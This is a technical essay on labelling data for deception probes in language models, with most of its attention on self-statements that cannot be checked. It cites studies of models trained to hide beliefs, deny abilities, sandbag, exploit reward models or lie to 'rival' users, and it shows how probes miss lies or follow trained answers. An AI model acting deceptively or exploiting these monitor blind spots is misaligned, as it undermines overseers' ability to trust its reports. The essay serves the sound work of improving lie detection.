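# Self-statements without ground truth in deception probe datasets

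## How deception probes are labelled, and which self-statements cannot be

A deception probe is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it produces text, and scores a response as honest or deceptive. AI safety researchers build these probes because a model's words alone may not reveal a lie, and because running a probe takes far less compute than having a second model read every transcript. A probe needs labelled examples for training and testing. If a response is about geography, researchers can label it by checking an atlas and asking the model a few questions. Models also make claims about themselves, such as that they are a certain product, don't know an answer, have no feelings, or want only to help. Anyone can check some of these self-statements, but others have no accepted test, and models learned their wording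 in training by their developers.

Researchers have not settled how to treat such uncheckable statements in a dataset. The question is hard because of how a probe uses labels.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, for every token. A probe uses the vectors from one layer, usually only those for the response tokens. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that the instructions before the response may tell the model to lie, so a probe that also used their vectors could infer the label from the instructions.

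The next step is to average the response's token vectors into one vector, z. The probe itself is a direction d, a list of equally many numbers, and the score is the dot product of the two:

s = d · z = d₁z₁ + d₂z₂ + … + dₙzₙ

Researchers commonly find d in one of two ways. They subtract the average vector of the honest training examples from the average vector of the deceptive ones, or they use logistic regression, which searches for the weights that best separate the two groups. For example, if each vector had only two numbers, and the deceptive examples averaged (3, 1) and the honest ones (1, 1), subtraction would give d = (2, 0). A new response at (2.5, 4) would then score 5, and another at (1, 4) would score 2. The second number doesn't affect either score because its average is the same in both groups. The direction therefore depends on how the examples were labelled, and it includes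 any average difference between the two groups, whether or not that difference has anything to do with lying.

Whether a score of 5 counts as deceptive depends on the threshold. Researchers usually set it by running the probe on answers to ordinary instructions, where lies should be rare, and picking the score that only 1% of those answers exceed. The detection rate is then the share of lies that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest responses that do. AUROC, the other common measure, doesn't use a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score honest answers higher than lies.

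A probe with a good AUROC can still miss lies at a given cutoff. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on lies in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, denied knowing something it knew. At the model's middle layer, the probe ranked these lies well but flagged none of them at the 1% cutoff. Cutoffs are also easy to set incorrectly. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reran an influential probe from the evaluation group Apollo Research and found that the released code set the threshold on the scores of single tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on a set of role-played lies from 96% to 73.2%.

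### Where the labels come from

Many deception probes are trained on instruction pairs, which take almost no work to label. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researcher instructs the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, then writes the beginning of a fact, such as "The blue whale is the", into the model's reply. The other half of the pair has the same unfinished fact under an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. The instruction serves as the label, and nobody has to check a statement for truth because the unfinished fact is neither true nor false.

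The instruction strongly affects what such a probe learns. Across 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. They conclude that the pairs capture an intent to deceive, but that may go too far, since they also report that these probes raise false alarms on fiction, role-play and some honest replies.

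Instruction pairs only postpone the labelling problem. To test whether a probe detects lies, researchers have to run it on complete replies and know which ones were lies. They also need to know this to train a probe on replies that a model wrote by itself.

### What makes a reply a lie

Much of this research defines a lie as an assertion the model believes to be false, and treats the model's belief as whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. Al Zami and colleagues take this definition from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that open-weight models produced. The definition does not mention an intent to mislead. Cooney and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires the statement to be false and the model to hold the contrary belief in the same context where it makes the statement, because a detector has nothing to find if that belief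 surfaces only in another conversation.

On either version, the facts alone do not determine the label. An atlas can show that "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, but not whether the model lied or made an honest mistake, so the researcher needs a separate measurement of belief. For their main test set, Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions with a single correct answer, kept only those that the model got right under a neutral prompt, and then collected its answers under 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that induce lying. The model's answer under the neutral prompt serves as a proxy for its belief.

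Some labels are still wrong, even for questions that have an answer key. Cooney and colleagues had another model re-examine one Liars' Bench dataset, built from multiple-choice questions about hazardous science. That model disagreed with the official answer behind 13% of the replies labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. Labels can also be wrong because a prompt meant to produce a lie sometimes changes the model's belief instead.

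### Sorting what models say about themselves

Self-statements differ in how much of this procedure survives. The table sorts them by what it would take to establish whether they are true.

| Class | Subject | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | Identity | "I am Qwen" | A record of which model is running |
| Checkable | Knowledge | "I do not know the answer" | Putting the question to the model in neutral wording, several times |
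| Checkable | Ability | "I cannot decode this text" | Setting the task |
| Checkable with privileged access | Hidden goal | "I have no secret objective" | Knowledge of the training, or sight of the model's private reasoning |
| Checkable with privileged access | Reason for an answer | "I judged the application on its merits" | Knowledge of what training rewarded, or experiments on the suspected cause |
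| Uncheckable | Feelings, experience | "I have no feelings" | No accepted test |
| Uncheckable | Sincerity | "I only want to help" | No accepted test |

Checkable self-statements are ordinary claims about the speaker. If a model has answered a question correctly under several harmless phrasings and then says that it does not know the answer, there is good reason to call the denial a lie. Claims about ability can be checked in the same way. One fine-tuned model in the survey by Cooney and colleagues follows instructions encoded in Base64 while denying that it can decode them.

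Privileged access means knowing something about the model that its conversation does not show. Cooney and colleagues trained each model to assume that the user is a particular gender, male or female, and to deny making any such assumption. One model's private reasoning includes the statement that it knows the user is female, but its visible reply denies having any information about the user's gender. An outsider who saw only the reply could not label it, but the researchers can because they planted the belief and can read the reasoning.

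A model's stated reason for an answer is harder to label. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a model whose training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to summarise disfavoured applicants more critically. If someone had asked why a summary was harsh and the model had cited the applicant's finances, only a person who knew about the biased reward would have had grounds to doubt the answer. Even that person could not have said whether the model was aware of the real cause.

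The line between checkable and uncheckable self-statements is not sharp. "I only want to help" is clearly suspect when it comes from a model trained to pursue another goal. An ordinary assistant has no planted goal to compare the statement with, and Smith and colleagues describe it as contested whether language models have drives and, if so, which ones.

### No fact, no knowledge of the fact, no belief

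"I have no feelings" could resist a label for several reasons, and they have different remedies.

A language model's statement about its feelings may be neither true nor false, perhaps because talk of feelings does not apply to it, or because the word "I" in its output does not refer to anything definite. If so, more access to the model or cleverer methods would not reveal a fact to label the statement by. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives some support to the second possibility with OLMo 2, a small open model whose developers released its training stages. Asked 25 times to write a diary entry as itself, the model described a human day 24 times, with details such as river walks and birdsong. Its "I" seems to take its meaning from the surrounding text.

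Other self-statements cannot be labelled because the labeller lacks a fact that someone else knows or could find out. Statements about hidden goals are often like this. Labelling them requires more access to the model, such as seeing its training records and private reasoning or running experiments on it.

The model may also have no belief about a question, even when the labeller knows the answer. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a list of yes-or-no questions about goals and training. It made four false confessions, including that it had a hidden objective, though nobody had given it one. They asked the same questions of a version that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, the network that grades answers during training. That version answered yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked if it had a "secret objective". The "no" is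 false, but calling it a lie assumes that the model believes the opposite, and the "yes" is weak evidence of that belief when a synonym changes the answer. Not all models are this erratic. On a related set of questions, Llama falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, and two newer Qwen models did so 2.5% of the time or less.

Smith and colleagues explain why a belief can be missing or indefinite. They count a system as believing something to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does. A model that believes Canberra is the capital of Australia will direct a traveller to the embassies there and answer a crossword clue about it correctly. It is much less clear what a model would do differently if it believed that it had feelings, apart from saying so. In a pure conversation, there is little evidence besides what the model says. They add that several beliefs may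 fit the same behaviour equally well, and there may be no further fact about which one the system has.

Which of these gaps prevents a label depends on the definition of a lie. Liars' Bench considers only the model's belief, so if someone could show that a model believes it has feelings, its denial would be a lie whether or not the belief is correct. The stricter definition of Cooney and colleagues also requires the denial to be false, so not knowing whether the model has feelings is enough to prevent a label. In practice, establishing the belief is the first obstacle under both definitions, because the usual way of measuring it fails.

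### When training supplied the sentence

A researcher can find out what a model believes about Canberra by asking it in a setting where nothing encourages a lie. But if the researcher asks about the model's feelings in that setting, the model gives the answer whose honesty is in doubt. Comparing the neutral answer with the suspect one cannot show whether the model is being honest, because the two answers are the same and come from the same training.

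Šekrst traced where the sentence comes from by counting phrases in training text. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, an older corpus of general text. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer one, and about 2,664 times per billion in the curated dialogues used to train OLMo 2 to act as an assistant. Training on those dialogues raised the probability the model gave to "feelings" as the continuation of "As an AI language model, I don't have" from 0.0013 to 0.25. A further stage of training then rewarded the answers that human or automatic judges preferred. None of those judges could see any inner state of the model, so if the denial were false, nothing in the process would have corrected it. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better as evidence than a trained claim to be conscious.

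*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of such denials in 115 models, likewise attributes them more to training reward than to any underlying state. It argues this partly by analogy with sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the problem further back, to human writing. Models learn from text full of first-person accounts of experience, so they can play a character that claims consciousness as easily as one that denies it. The usual signs of a mind therefore lose their value as evidence of one.

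A belief test needs a setting that does not push the model towards either answer, and the results so far do not suggest which setting to choose. Asked plainly whether it is conscious, the finished OLMo 2 model said no in 23 of 25 attempts. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines, it said yes in 19 of 25. When asked for a one-word answer without hedging, a request that favours neither side, it said no 15 times and yes 9 times. This model is very small by current standards, at about one billion parameters, but the answers of larger systems can shift too. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) asked seven commercial models about their present experience. Without any preparation, six of them never reported one, and the seventh, Claude 4 Opus, always did. After a prompt telling them to keep their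 attention on their own focusing, all seven reported experience in 66% to 100% of trials. Berg and colleagues do not take this as direct evidence of consciousness, and it is not obvious which of the two conditions is the one without pressure.

The statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia" can be labelled even though the model learned it in training, because the model's belief about Canberra also shows in answers that no one trained to match it. Šekrst grants that people learn to talk about feelings too, but in her view there is independent evidence that their reports vary with their states. She finds no such evidence for the models she studied.

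Cooney and colleagues point out that verifying lies is circular, because proving that a model believes what it denies already means detecting a lie. Every test set of verified lies therefore contains only lies that somebody has detected in at least one setting. Lies about knowing a user's gender can be included, because the knowledge shows in the model's private reasoning and in how it translates a sentence into French. Nobody knows of a setting that would reveal hidden feelings, if models have any.

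### Neither sincere nor a lie

A self-statement that a model was trained to produce may be neither honest nor a lie. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from the study of animal behaviour to separate conditioned from strategic deception. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator by reflex. A dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden may whine when it only wants to play. Its owner ends up with a false belief, but the dog need have no idea of the owner's beliefs. This is conditioned deception, in which a cue sets off a behaviour that misleads. Strategic deception is an action taken because of what it will make someone else think, such as a poker player's bluff. Their example from machine learning is a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Most likely it has learned a response to the name and is not trying to convince Alice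 of anything.

We can distinguish a strategy from a conditioned response by changing what the audience believes and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. A dog that keeps whining at an owner who is clearly not fooled is probably not strategising. One of Šekrst's experiments is relevant, though it was not designed as such a test. When she removed the formatting markers that signal the assistant's turn, OLMo 2's rate of claiming consciousness on plain questions rose from 8.0% to 32.4%. A conditioned response would change like this when its cue disappears, but a speaker managing its listener's beliefs has no reason to change its claims when the formatting changes.

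If a trained self-description is false, the model might sincerely believe it, might know it is false and be lying, or might have learned to give this answer to this kind of question without internally registering it as false. Cooney and colleagues take this last possibility, a conditioned response, seriously enough to doubt the labels on many existing fine-tuned "liars". The developers of one such set, built to underperform on tests, concede that their models probably do not think of themselves as underperforming. Smith and colleagues see a natural counterpart in models that deny abilities they plainly show elsewhere, and write that it is an open question whether those models are aware of the contradiction.

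Smith and colleagues expect conditioned deception to run on separate mechanisms for each behaviour, with no common signal of deceit. If so, a low probe score on "I have no feelings" could come from a true statement, a sincere mistake or a false statement produced by conditioning. If a dataset labels all three "honest", the low score will count as a success in every case.

Dataset builders can handle self-statements without ground truth in several ways. The simplest is to force a label, marking "I have no feelings" as either honest or a lie and treating it like any other reply. They can also exclude these statements and keep only those whose labels they can defend, or give them a third label, separate from "honest" and "lie". Another option is to label each statement by whether it is consistent with the model's other answers or with its behaviour.

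## Giving the statements an ordinary honest-or-lie label

A dataset can end up with forced labels that no one chose. If a researcher collects a model's everyday replies and marks them all as honest, every "As an AI, I don't have feelings" becomes an honest example. The other treatments aim to replace this default, but it takes no extra work and can help keep a monitor from flagging such sentences. Deployed assistants produce them constantly, so a monitor that flagged each one would be useless.

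### How the labels get in

Ordinary assistant behaviour is the easiest source of honest examples. One instruction pair in Natarajan and colleagues' collection uses "You are an AI assistant" as the honest instruction and "You are a deceptive AI assistant" as the deceptive one, so behaving as the usual assistant counts as honest.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit version of this practice. It measures a model's belief in the usual way, by its consistent answers, using the answers the model gives as a helpful assistant. Any reply that contradicts them counts as a lie, even if the model is playing a character who holds the opposite view. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and discarded the questions that the assistant got wrong. The questions were about matters of fact, such as the shape of the Earth, so the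 correct answers provided a second check on the labels. Statements about feelings have no such check, so a consistent denial of feelings would automatically count as honest.

Forced labels can also come from sets of questions about the model itself that include an answer key. In 2023, researchers building an early lie detector for GPT-3.5 used three such sets from a collection by Anthropic. The key gives "no" for "Do you need sleep?" and "yes" for "Does human feedback change your weights?" Both answers follow from how developers build these models. Models without instruction training did badly on the questions, so the researchers used them only with instruction-trained models. That was sensible, since a model can't lie about something it doesn't know. But it means that a model passes the knowledge check only after training has taught it its developer's description. This hardly matters for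 sleep, where anyone can confirm the answer. If the question were "Do you have feelings?", passing the check would show only that the training had worked. Taking the key from the model's own answers would be no safer, because unmodified models sometimes confess to hidden goals they don't have.

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, built a newer set to find out whether open-weight models believe their own denials of sentience. To train classifiers for belief, they used yes-or-no questions about humans, language models in general and the model itself, such as whether it can process variable sequence lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of the questions, and the first author edited them. Kaiser and Enderby then added 100 questions on whether the model knows about drug synthesis, weapons or violent crime, and assumed the true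 answer was always yes. This assumption is plausible for a large model but less so for the smallest one they studied, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

Some probes are built from a single self-statement. Von Klinski and colleagues re-tested two of them. The first gets its direction from asking "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no". The second does the same kind of subtraction with "Are you being deceptive?", asked without context. The test used Llama 3.3 70B's answers to factual questions, and the model gave the false ones while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The two probes had AUROCs of 0.549 and 0.196, while most of the other older probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94.

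No fixed direction for the second probe works both in the test where it scored 0.196 and in another version that von Klinski and colleagues ran. The probe's builders had chosen its direction by experiment, against what one would expect, and reversing it would raise the 0.196 to 0.804. In the other version, the true and false answers followed the same character prompt, so the prompt no longer revealed the label. The probe scored 0.655 there, and reversing it would lower that to 0.345.

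### What a forced label does to the probe

Researchers often infer a lot from the difference between two class averages. For example, *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) treats the difference between truthful and deceptive examples as capturing the model's "intent". Some algebra shows that the difference captures more than this when the classes contain self-statements.

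Let m_honest be the average activation vector of the honest examples with sound labels, and m_lie the average of the lies. A difference-of-means probe uses the direction

d = m_lie − m_honest

Now suppose that self-statements, with average m_s, make up a share e of the honest class. The average of that class becomes (1 − e)m_honest + e·m_s, and the new direction is

d′ = d − e(m_s − m_honest)

If self-statements are labelled honest, the probe will give lower deception scores to text that shares the features distinguishing them from other honest answers. These could be the first person, a disclaiming tone or an opening such as "As an AI". Later replies in the same assistant style will then score lower because of their style alone, even if they are lies.

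If the self-statements make up a share e of the lie class instead, the direction becomes

d′ = d + e(m_s − m_lie)

and replies in the assistant register tend to score higher, whether or not they are lies.

In the earlier two-number example, the honest examples averaged (1, 1), the lies averaged (3, 1), and d was (2, 0). Suppose the second number records the assistant register, the self-statements average (1, 5), and e is one quarter. Labelling the self-statements honest changes the direction to (2, −1), and labelling them lies changes it to (1.5, 1).

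| Response | Activations | Score without self-statements | Score if they are labelled honest | Score if they are labelled lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest answer | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary lie | (3, 1) | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Honest answer in assistant register | (1, 5) | 2 | −3 | 6.5 |
| Lie in assistant register | (3, 5) | 6 | 1 | 9.5 |

If the self-statements are labelled honest, a lie in the assistant register scores no higher than an ordinary honest answer. It still scores 4 points above an honest answer in the same register, so a test set containing only assistant-style replies would not reveal the problem. The problem appears when a single cutoff is used for every kind of reply.

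If the self-statements are labeled as lies, the probe detects lies in the assistant register, but it also scores an honest reply in that register above an ordinary lie. Researchers commonly set the cutoff using everyday assistant replies, and here they would have to put it above 6.5 to avoid constant false alarms. The probe would then miss the ordinary lie, which scores 5.5.

The shift is the share e multiplied by a distance, so a few self-statements do little harm unless their activations are far from the rest of the class. A builder can also cancel much of the shift by adding an equal share of lies in the same register to the other class. These could be verified lies about checkable matters, such as a false "I do not know the answer". Logistic regression has no equally simple formula. It can give the register little weight if both classes contain it, but this is not guaranteed.

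Forced labels distort test scores as well. Since AUROC compares lies with honest answers in pairs, a share e of self-statements among the honest test examples gives a result of

(1 − e)A + e·A_s

where A is the AUROC against the other honest answers and A_s is the AUROC against the self-statements. Imagine a perfect detector, and suppose that the model's denials of feelings really are lies, with the same scores as its other lies. A would be 1 and A_s would be 0.5, so with e at one quarter the detector would get 0.875. A probe that separated the other examples equally well, but had learned to give every denial a low score, would get 1.0. The test would favour the probe that missed the lies.

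### Relabelling statements that are neither true nor false

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) measures how much relabelling disturbs probes. It applies a method called P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth) to 21 open models in three domains: city locations, uses of medicines and word meanings. Each domain has true statements, false statements and statements that are neither. Some of those that are neither come from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Others use invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

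The researchers first train a probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabel one group of the "neither" statements as true, retrain the probe on the same activations, and run both versions on held-out true statements. They count the statements that the first version classed as true and the second did not. For their main probe, which models "neither" as a separate direction, the median share of such statements across models stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words.

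The paper also reports much larger figures from an experiment on the models' answers. The researchers put 100 "neither" statements before a question about a true statement and recorded whether the model still judged it true. With invented names, the median share of true statements that the models stopped judging true was 51% to 53% for cities and 49% to 67% for words. The experiment used no probe or training labels, so these figures measure the effect of a misleading prompt and can't be used to estimate the harm from forced labels.

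The low probing figures depend on the type of probe. Dies and colleagues repeated the experiment with a difference-of-means probe, and the table gives the share of true statements that each type of probe lost, pooled over all 21 models. Because of the pooling, the shares can differ slightly from the medians. The "random noise" rows are a control in which the researchers labelled random vectors as true after matching them to the statistics of real activations.

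| Relabelled as true | Probe | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names, fiction-like spelling | Main probe | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Invented names, fiction-like spelling | Difference of means | 8.0% | 8.2% | 20.4% |
| Fiction | Main probe | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Fiction | Difference of means | 6.0% | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| Random noise | Main probe | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| Random noise | Difference of means | 40.0% | 53.5% | 78.9% |

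Dies and colleagues regard the larger losses as an artefact of relying on class averages, rather than a sign that the models' representations are unstable. That is fair, but the artefact still matters to a dataset builder because the labels determine the probe. The results also fit the algebra loosely. The invented and fictional statements made up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the enlarged "true" class for cities and medicines, and about half of it for words, where the losses were greatest. The fit can't be exact, because relabelling moves statements out of one class as well as into the other, and the domains differ in other ways.

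The statements that lost their status tended to be ambiguous, technical or borderline, such as the claim that a violin is a string. If deception probes behave similarly, forced labels would make them miss the less clear-cut lies first.

All of this evidence comes from statements about invented and fictional entities, not about the model itself, and the labels mark truth rather than honesty. A trained denial such as "I have no feelings" is also far more familiar to a model than an invented name like Norminsk. Fiction, which models have probably seen in training, mostly disturbed probes less than invented names did, so the denial might disturb a probe less than these figures suggest. But in the algebra, the effect depends on how far the denial's activations lie from those of other honest answers, which P-StaT did not measure.

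### When the truthful answer is also the prescribed one

A probe can learn the wrong thing even if every label is correct. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit, and the model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe cannot succeed by recognising a particular letter. Some models learned this behaviour through rewards, and others followed an instruction.

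Jayabahu trained logistic-regression probes to read the secret bit from the activations just before the answer. On ally trials, the bit is always the same as the answer that the game prescribes. A probe trained only on those trials would therefore receive exactly the same labels whether the researcher meant to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two are opposites, which gives a fixed relation between the probe's scores there:

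AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

One of the models, Gemma 2 9B, had learned through rewards to lie on every rival trial. The probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth at the final layer across three training runs. When Jayabahu trained a probe on ally and rival trials together, it scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the ally-only probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. In four other reward-trained configurations that lied on nearly every rival trial, the ally-only probes scored at most 0.056 and the mixed probes scored 1.000.

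Besides breaking the aliasing, the mixed probe had the advantage of about twice as many training examples, including lies the researcher had already labelled. It may also be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu checked this with a version where the model has to compare two quantities to work out the bit. A mixed probe reached 1.000 there too, though only in deeper layers, and no model lied reliably in that version.

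Even with aliasing, a probe may not follow the prescribed answer. Probes trained only on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for two models that had learned to give every rival the same answer. Testing a probe on more honest examples cannot show whether it follows the prescribed answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, two probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

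Instruction pairs have a milder form of the problem. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often their label matches what the model actually did on trials where the deceptive instruction asks for a lie:

agreement = ½[(1 − h) + l]

Here h is the rate of lying under the honest instruction and l is the rate under the deceptive one. For Llama 3.1 8B, h was 11.8% and l was 68.8%, so the label was right about 78% of the time. A researcher can compute this accuracy for a secret bit, but not for a forced label on "I have no feelings", because both rates are unknown.

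Von Klinski and colleagues found evidence of aliasing in probes that other researchers had built for general use. In one of their tests, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and the incorrect one follows the format, "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, every older probe scored below chance, from 0.032 to 0.393, except the one based on "Are you being deceptive?", which points in the opposite direction. The probe with the largest training set, almost 130,000 responses, scored lowest, so more data of the same kind evidently does not fix the problem.

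Their own probe also trains on questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so that the compliant answer is false. It scored 1.000 on the bracket test, but they had designed the training data around this problem. Its score of 0.976 on true and false answers under the same character prompt is better evidence that the change helped.

### Trained self-descriptions as aliased examples

Neither the secret-bit game nor the bracket test involves self-descriptions, so applying their lesson here is an inference. Suppose a dataset labels "I have no feelings" and "I only want to help" as honest. Training taught the model to give both answers, so the honest label coincides with the trained answer, as it does on ally trials. A probe could fit these examples by detecting honesty or by detecting a trained answer. Changing the labels to "lie" would only associate trained answers with lying instead.

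Jayabahu's remedy would need examples in which the truthful answer and the trained one are known to differ. Researchers can create such examples for hidden goals or denied knowledge, but not for feelings. The risk also applies to statements that can be checked. If training happens to teach a model to deny something it knows, a probe that detects trained answers would label the denial honest.

The study by Kaiser and Enderby comes closest to testing this worry. Their questions about dangerous knowledge work like rival trials, since training pushes the model towards "no" and the true answer is presumably "yes". They also trained the classifiers on copies of their questions with an instruction to always answer "yes" or always answer "no", which separates the true answer from the one the model is about to give.

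Despite these precautions, their difference-of-means classifier largely followed the output. When they told Qwen3-32B to answer yes to everything, the classifier's average probability that the model was sentient rose from about 0.15 to 0.79. It also failed to flag denials of dangerous knowledge. Logistic regression did much better with the same data. Under the same instruction, its probability that the model was sentient stayed below 0.25. When the model denied having knowledge on new questions about fraud and hacking, the classifier's probability that the true answer was yes was close to 1. Under normal instructions, its average probability of sentience was 0.07, similar to the model's own 0.12 probability of answering "yes".

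Kaiser and Enderby conclude that they have no clear evidence of untruthful denials. Their results do show that a probe doesn't necessarily classify every trained denial as honest. Their case is also stronger because a classifier trained on ordinary facts, such as those about cities and animals, gave almost the same result for sentience (0.06), so the self-knowledge questions can't be the only cause of that result. But with ordinary facts, too, the truthful answer is normally the one that training rewards. The only examples in which the truth contradicted a trained self-description were about dangerous knowledge, and the new questions on fraud and hacking were similar. A classifier that had learned to classify denials of dangerous knowledge as lies and other trained answers as honest would have produced the same results.

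## Leaving the statements out

A dataset builder who can't justify either label for "I have no feelings" can leave the sentence out. This avoids training the probe on a wrong label, and the builder doesn't have to settle whether machines have feelings. Researchers already discard a lot of material for similar reasons. But what they discard is not a random sample, and the finished probe will still produce a score whenever a model says such a sentence.

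### How builders decide what to remove

The usual filter keeps only questions that the model can answer correctly. Cooney and colleagues applied it to the trivia questions in their main test set and to the training data for two of their detectors. One of these detectors classifies the pattern of the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions that are asked after a suspicious answer. To train it, they kept only the science questions that the model answered correctly under a harmless instruction. Before training their classifiers, Kaiser and Enderby put each question to the model plainly and dropped it if the model gave the correct answer a probability below 0.5.

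These filters treat a wrong answer to a plain question as ignorance, but it could also be an unprompted lie. A model that has learned in training to deny knowing how to assemble a firearm will also deny it under a neutral prompt, so it will fail the knowledge check and the filter will remove the question. Kaiser and Enderby's description of their filter makes no exception for the questions about dangerous knowledge, where they expected such denials. If the filter did cover those questions, it kept only the ones the model answered frankly. False denials would then have entered the training data only through the copies that instruct the model to answer "no" to everything.

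Other filters require evidence of a belief. When Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide something, they removed every transcript in which the model's private reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. They also left out one model because it did not lie consistently enough to supply training data.

A dataset builder can have a judge, usually another language model, decide what to leave out. Cooney and colleagues used Claude 4.6 Opus to remove trivia questions whose listed answer was wrong or not unique. One of their detectors is also a judge, which rates its confidence that a reply is a lie from 0 to 10, and ratings of 8 or higher count as lies. Someone using such a judge to label replies could keep those with very high or very low ratings and drop the rest. This would remove many doubtful labels, but also many of the subtler lies.

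Cooney and colleagues also removed one kind of self-statement. To train a new probe, they asked models which country a famous city is in, then asked "did you lie in the last message?" The probe reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no". They discarded cases where a model answered honestly and then confessed to lying. This is reasonable because a false confession is a poor example of either honesty or deceit, but it means that every "yes" left in the training data follows a real lie. The probe may therefore learn to treat the word itself as a sign of lying, which would make it unreliable on a model that often confesses falsely, as Llama 3.3 70B does.

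### Training and testing are separate decisions

A builder can exclude self-statements from the training data, the test data or both. If they are missing from training, the probe's score on them is an extrapolation. On average, a self-statement will score higher than an ordinary honest answer by

d · (m_s − m_honest)

where m_s and m_honest are again the average activations of the two groups. Training determines d without any reference to m_s, so this difference can come out positive or negative.

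In the two-number example, where the second number records the assistant register, honest answers average (1, 1) and self-statements average (1, 5). The table shows what happens if the lies in the training set use that register slightly more or slightly less than the honest answers. None of the three training sets contains self-statements.

| Average of the training lies | Direction | Score of an honest answer | Score of an average lie | Score of a self-statement |
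|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| (3, 2) | (2, 1) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| (3, 0) | (2, −1) | 1 | 6 | −3 |

All three probes separate ordinary lies from ordinary honest answers. The first gives "I have no feelings" the same score as an honest answer, the second scores it close to a lie, and the third scores it as more honest than anything else in the table. These scores differ because of an accidental difference between two groups of sentences about other subjects. Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers, so many such accidental differences can occur.

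Checking the probe on more ordinary examples would not show which case applies. Kaiser and Enderby set aside a fifth of their checkable questions, chose the layer where each classifier was most accurate on that fifth, and then ran the classifiers on questions about sentience. Two classifiers trained on the same questions gave very different answers on the sentience questions when the model was instructed to say yes to everything.

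They could still test the classifiers for consistency, which needs no labels. They asked each question in two forms, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" and "Is it true that you do not have subjective experiences?" If a classifier reads a belief, its probabilities of "yes" for the two forms should add up to about 1. Kaiser and Enderby consider this condition partly satisfied. The test can expose a bad classifier, but a classifier that had only learned which answer training prescribes would also pass, so passing doesn't confirm that a classifier is good.

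If a builder leaves self-statements out of the test data, the published score will be the same whether the probe behaves well or badly on them. The builder could even train on self-statements with forced labels, test without them, and never see the resulting damage. The builder can still run the probe on the excluded statements and count how many it flags, which needs no labels.

### What the missing labels could change

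That count is enough to work out how much the exclusion could distort the reported rates. For example, a hypothetical test set might contain 450 honest answers, 450 lies and 100 uncheckable self-statements. The probe flags 9 of the honest answers, 360 of the lies and 40 of the self-statements. If the builder leaves the self-statements out, the false-alarm rate is 9/450, or 2%, and the detection rate is 360/450, or 80%.

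Now suppose each self-statement is either honest or a lie, but nobody can find out which. The results depend on how many of the 40 flagged statements and how many of the 60 unflagged ones are lies.

| True status of the 100 self-statements | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 9/450 = 2.0% | 360/450 = 80.0% |
| All honest | 49/550 = 8.9% | 360/450 = 80.0% |
| All lies | 9/450 = 2.0% | 400/550 = 72.7% |
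| Flagged ones are lies, the rest honest | 9/510 = 1.8% | 400/490 = 81.6% |
| Flagged ones are honest, the rest lies | 49/490 = 10.0% | 360/510 = 70.6% |

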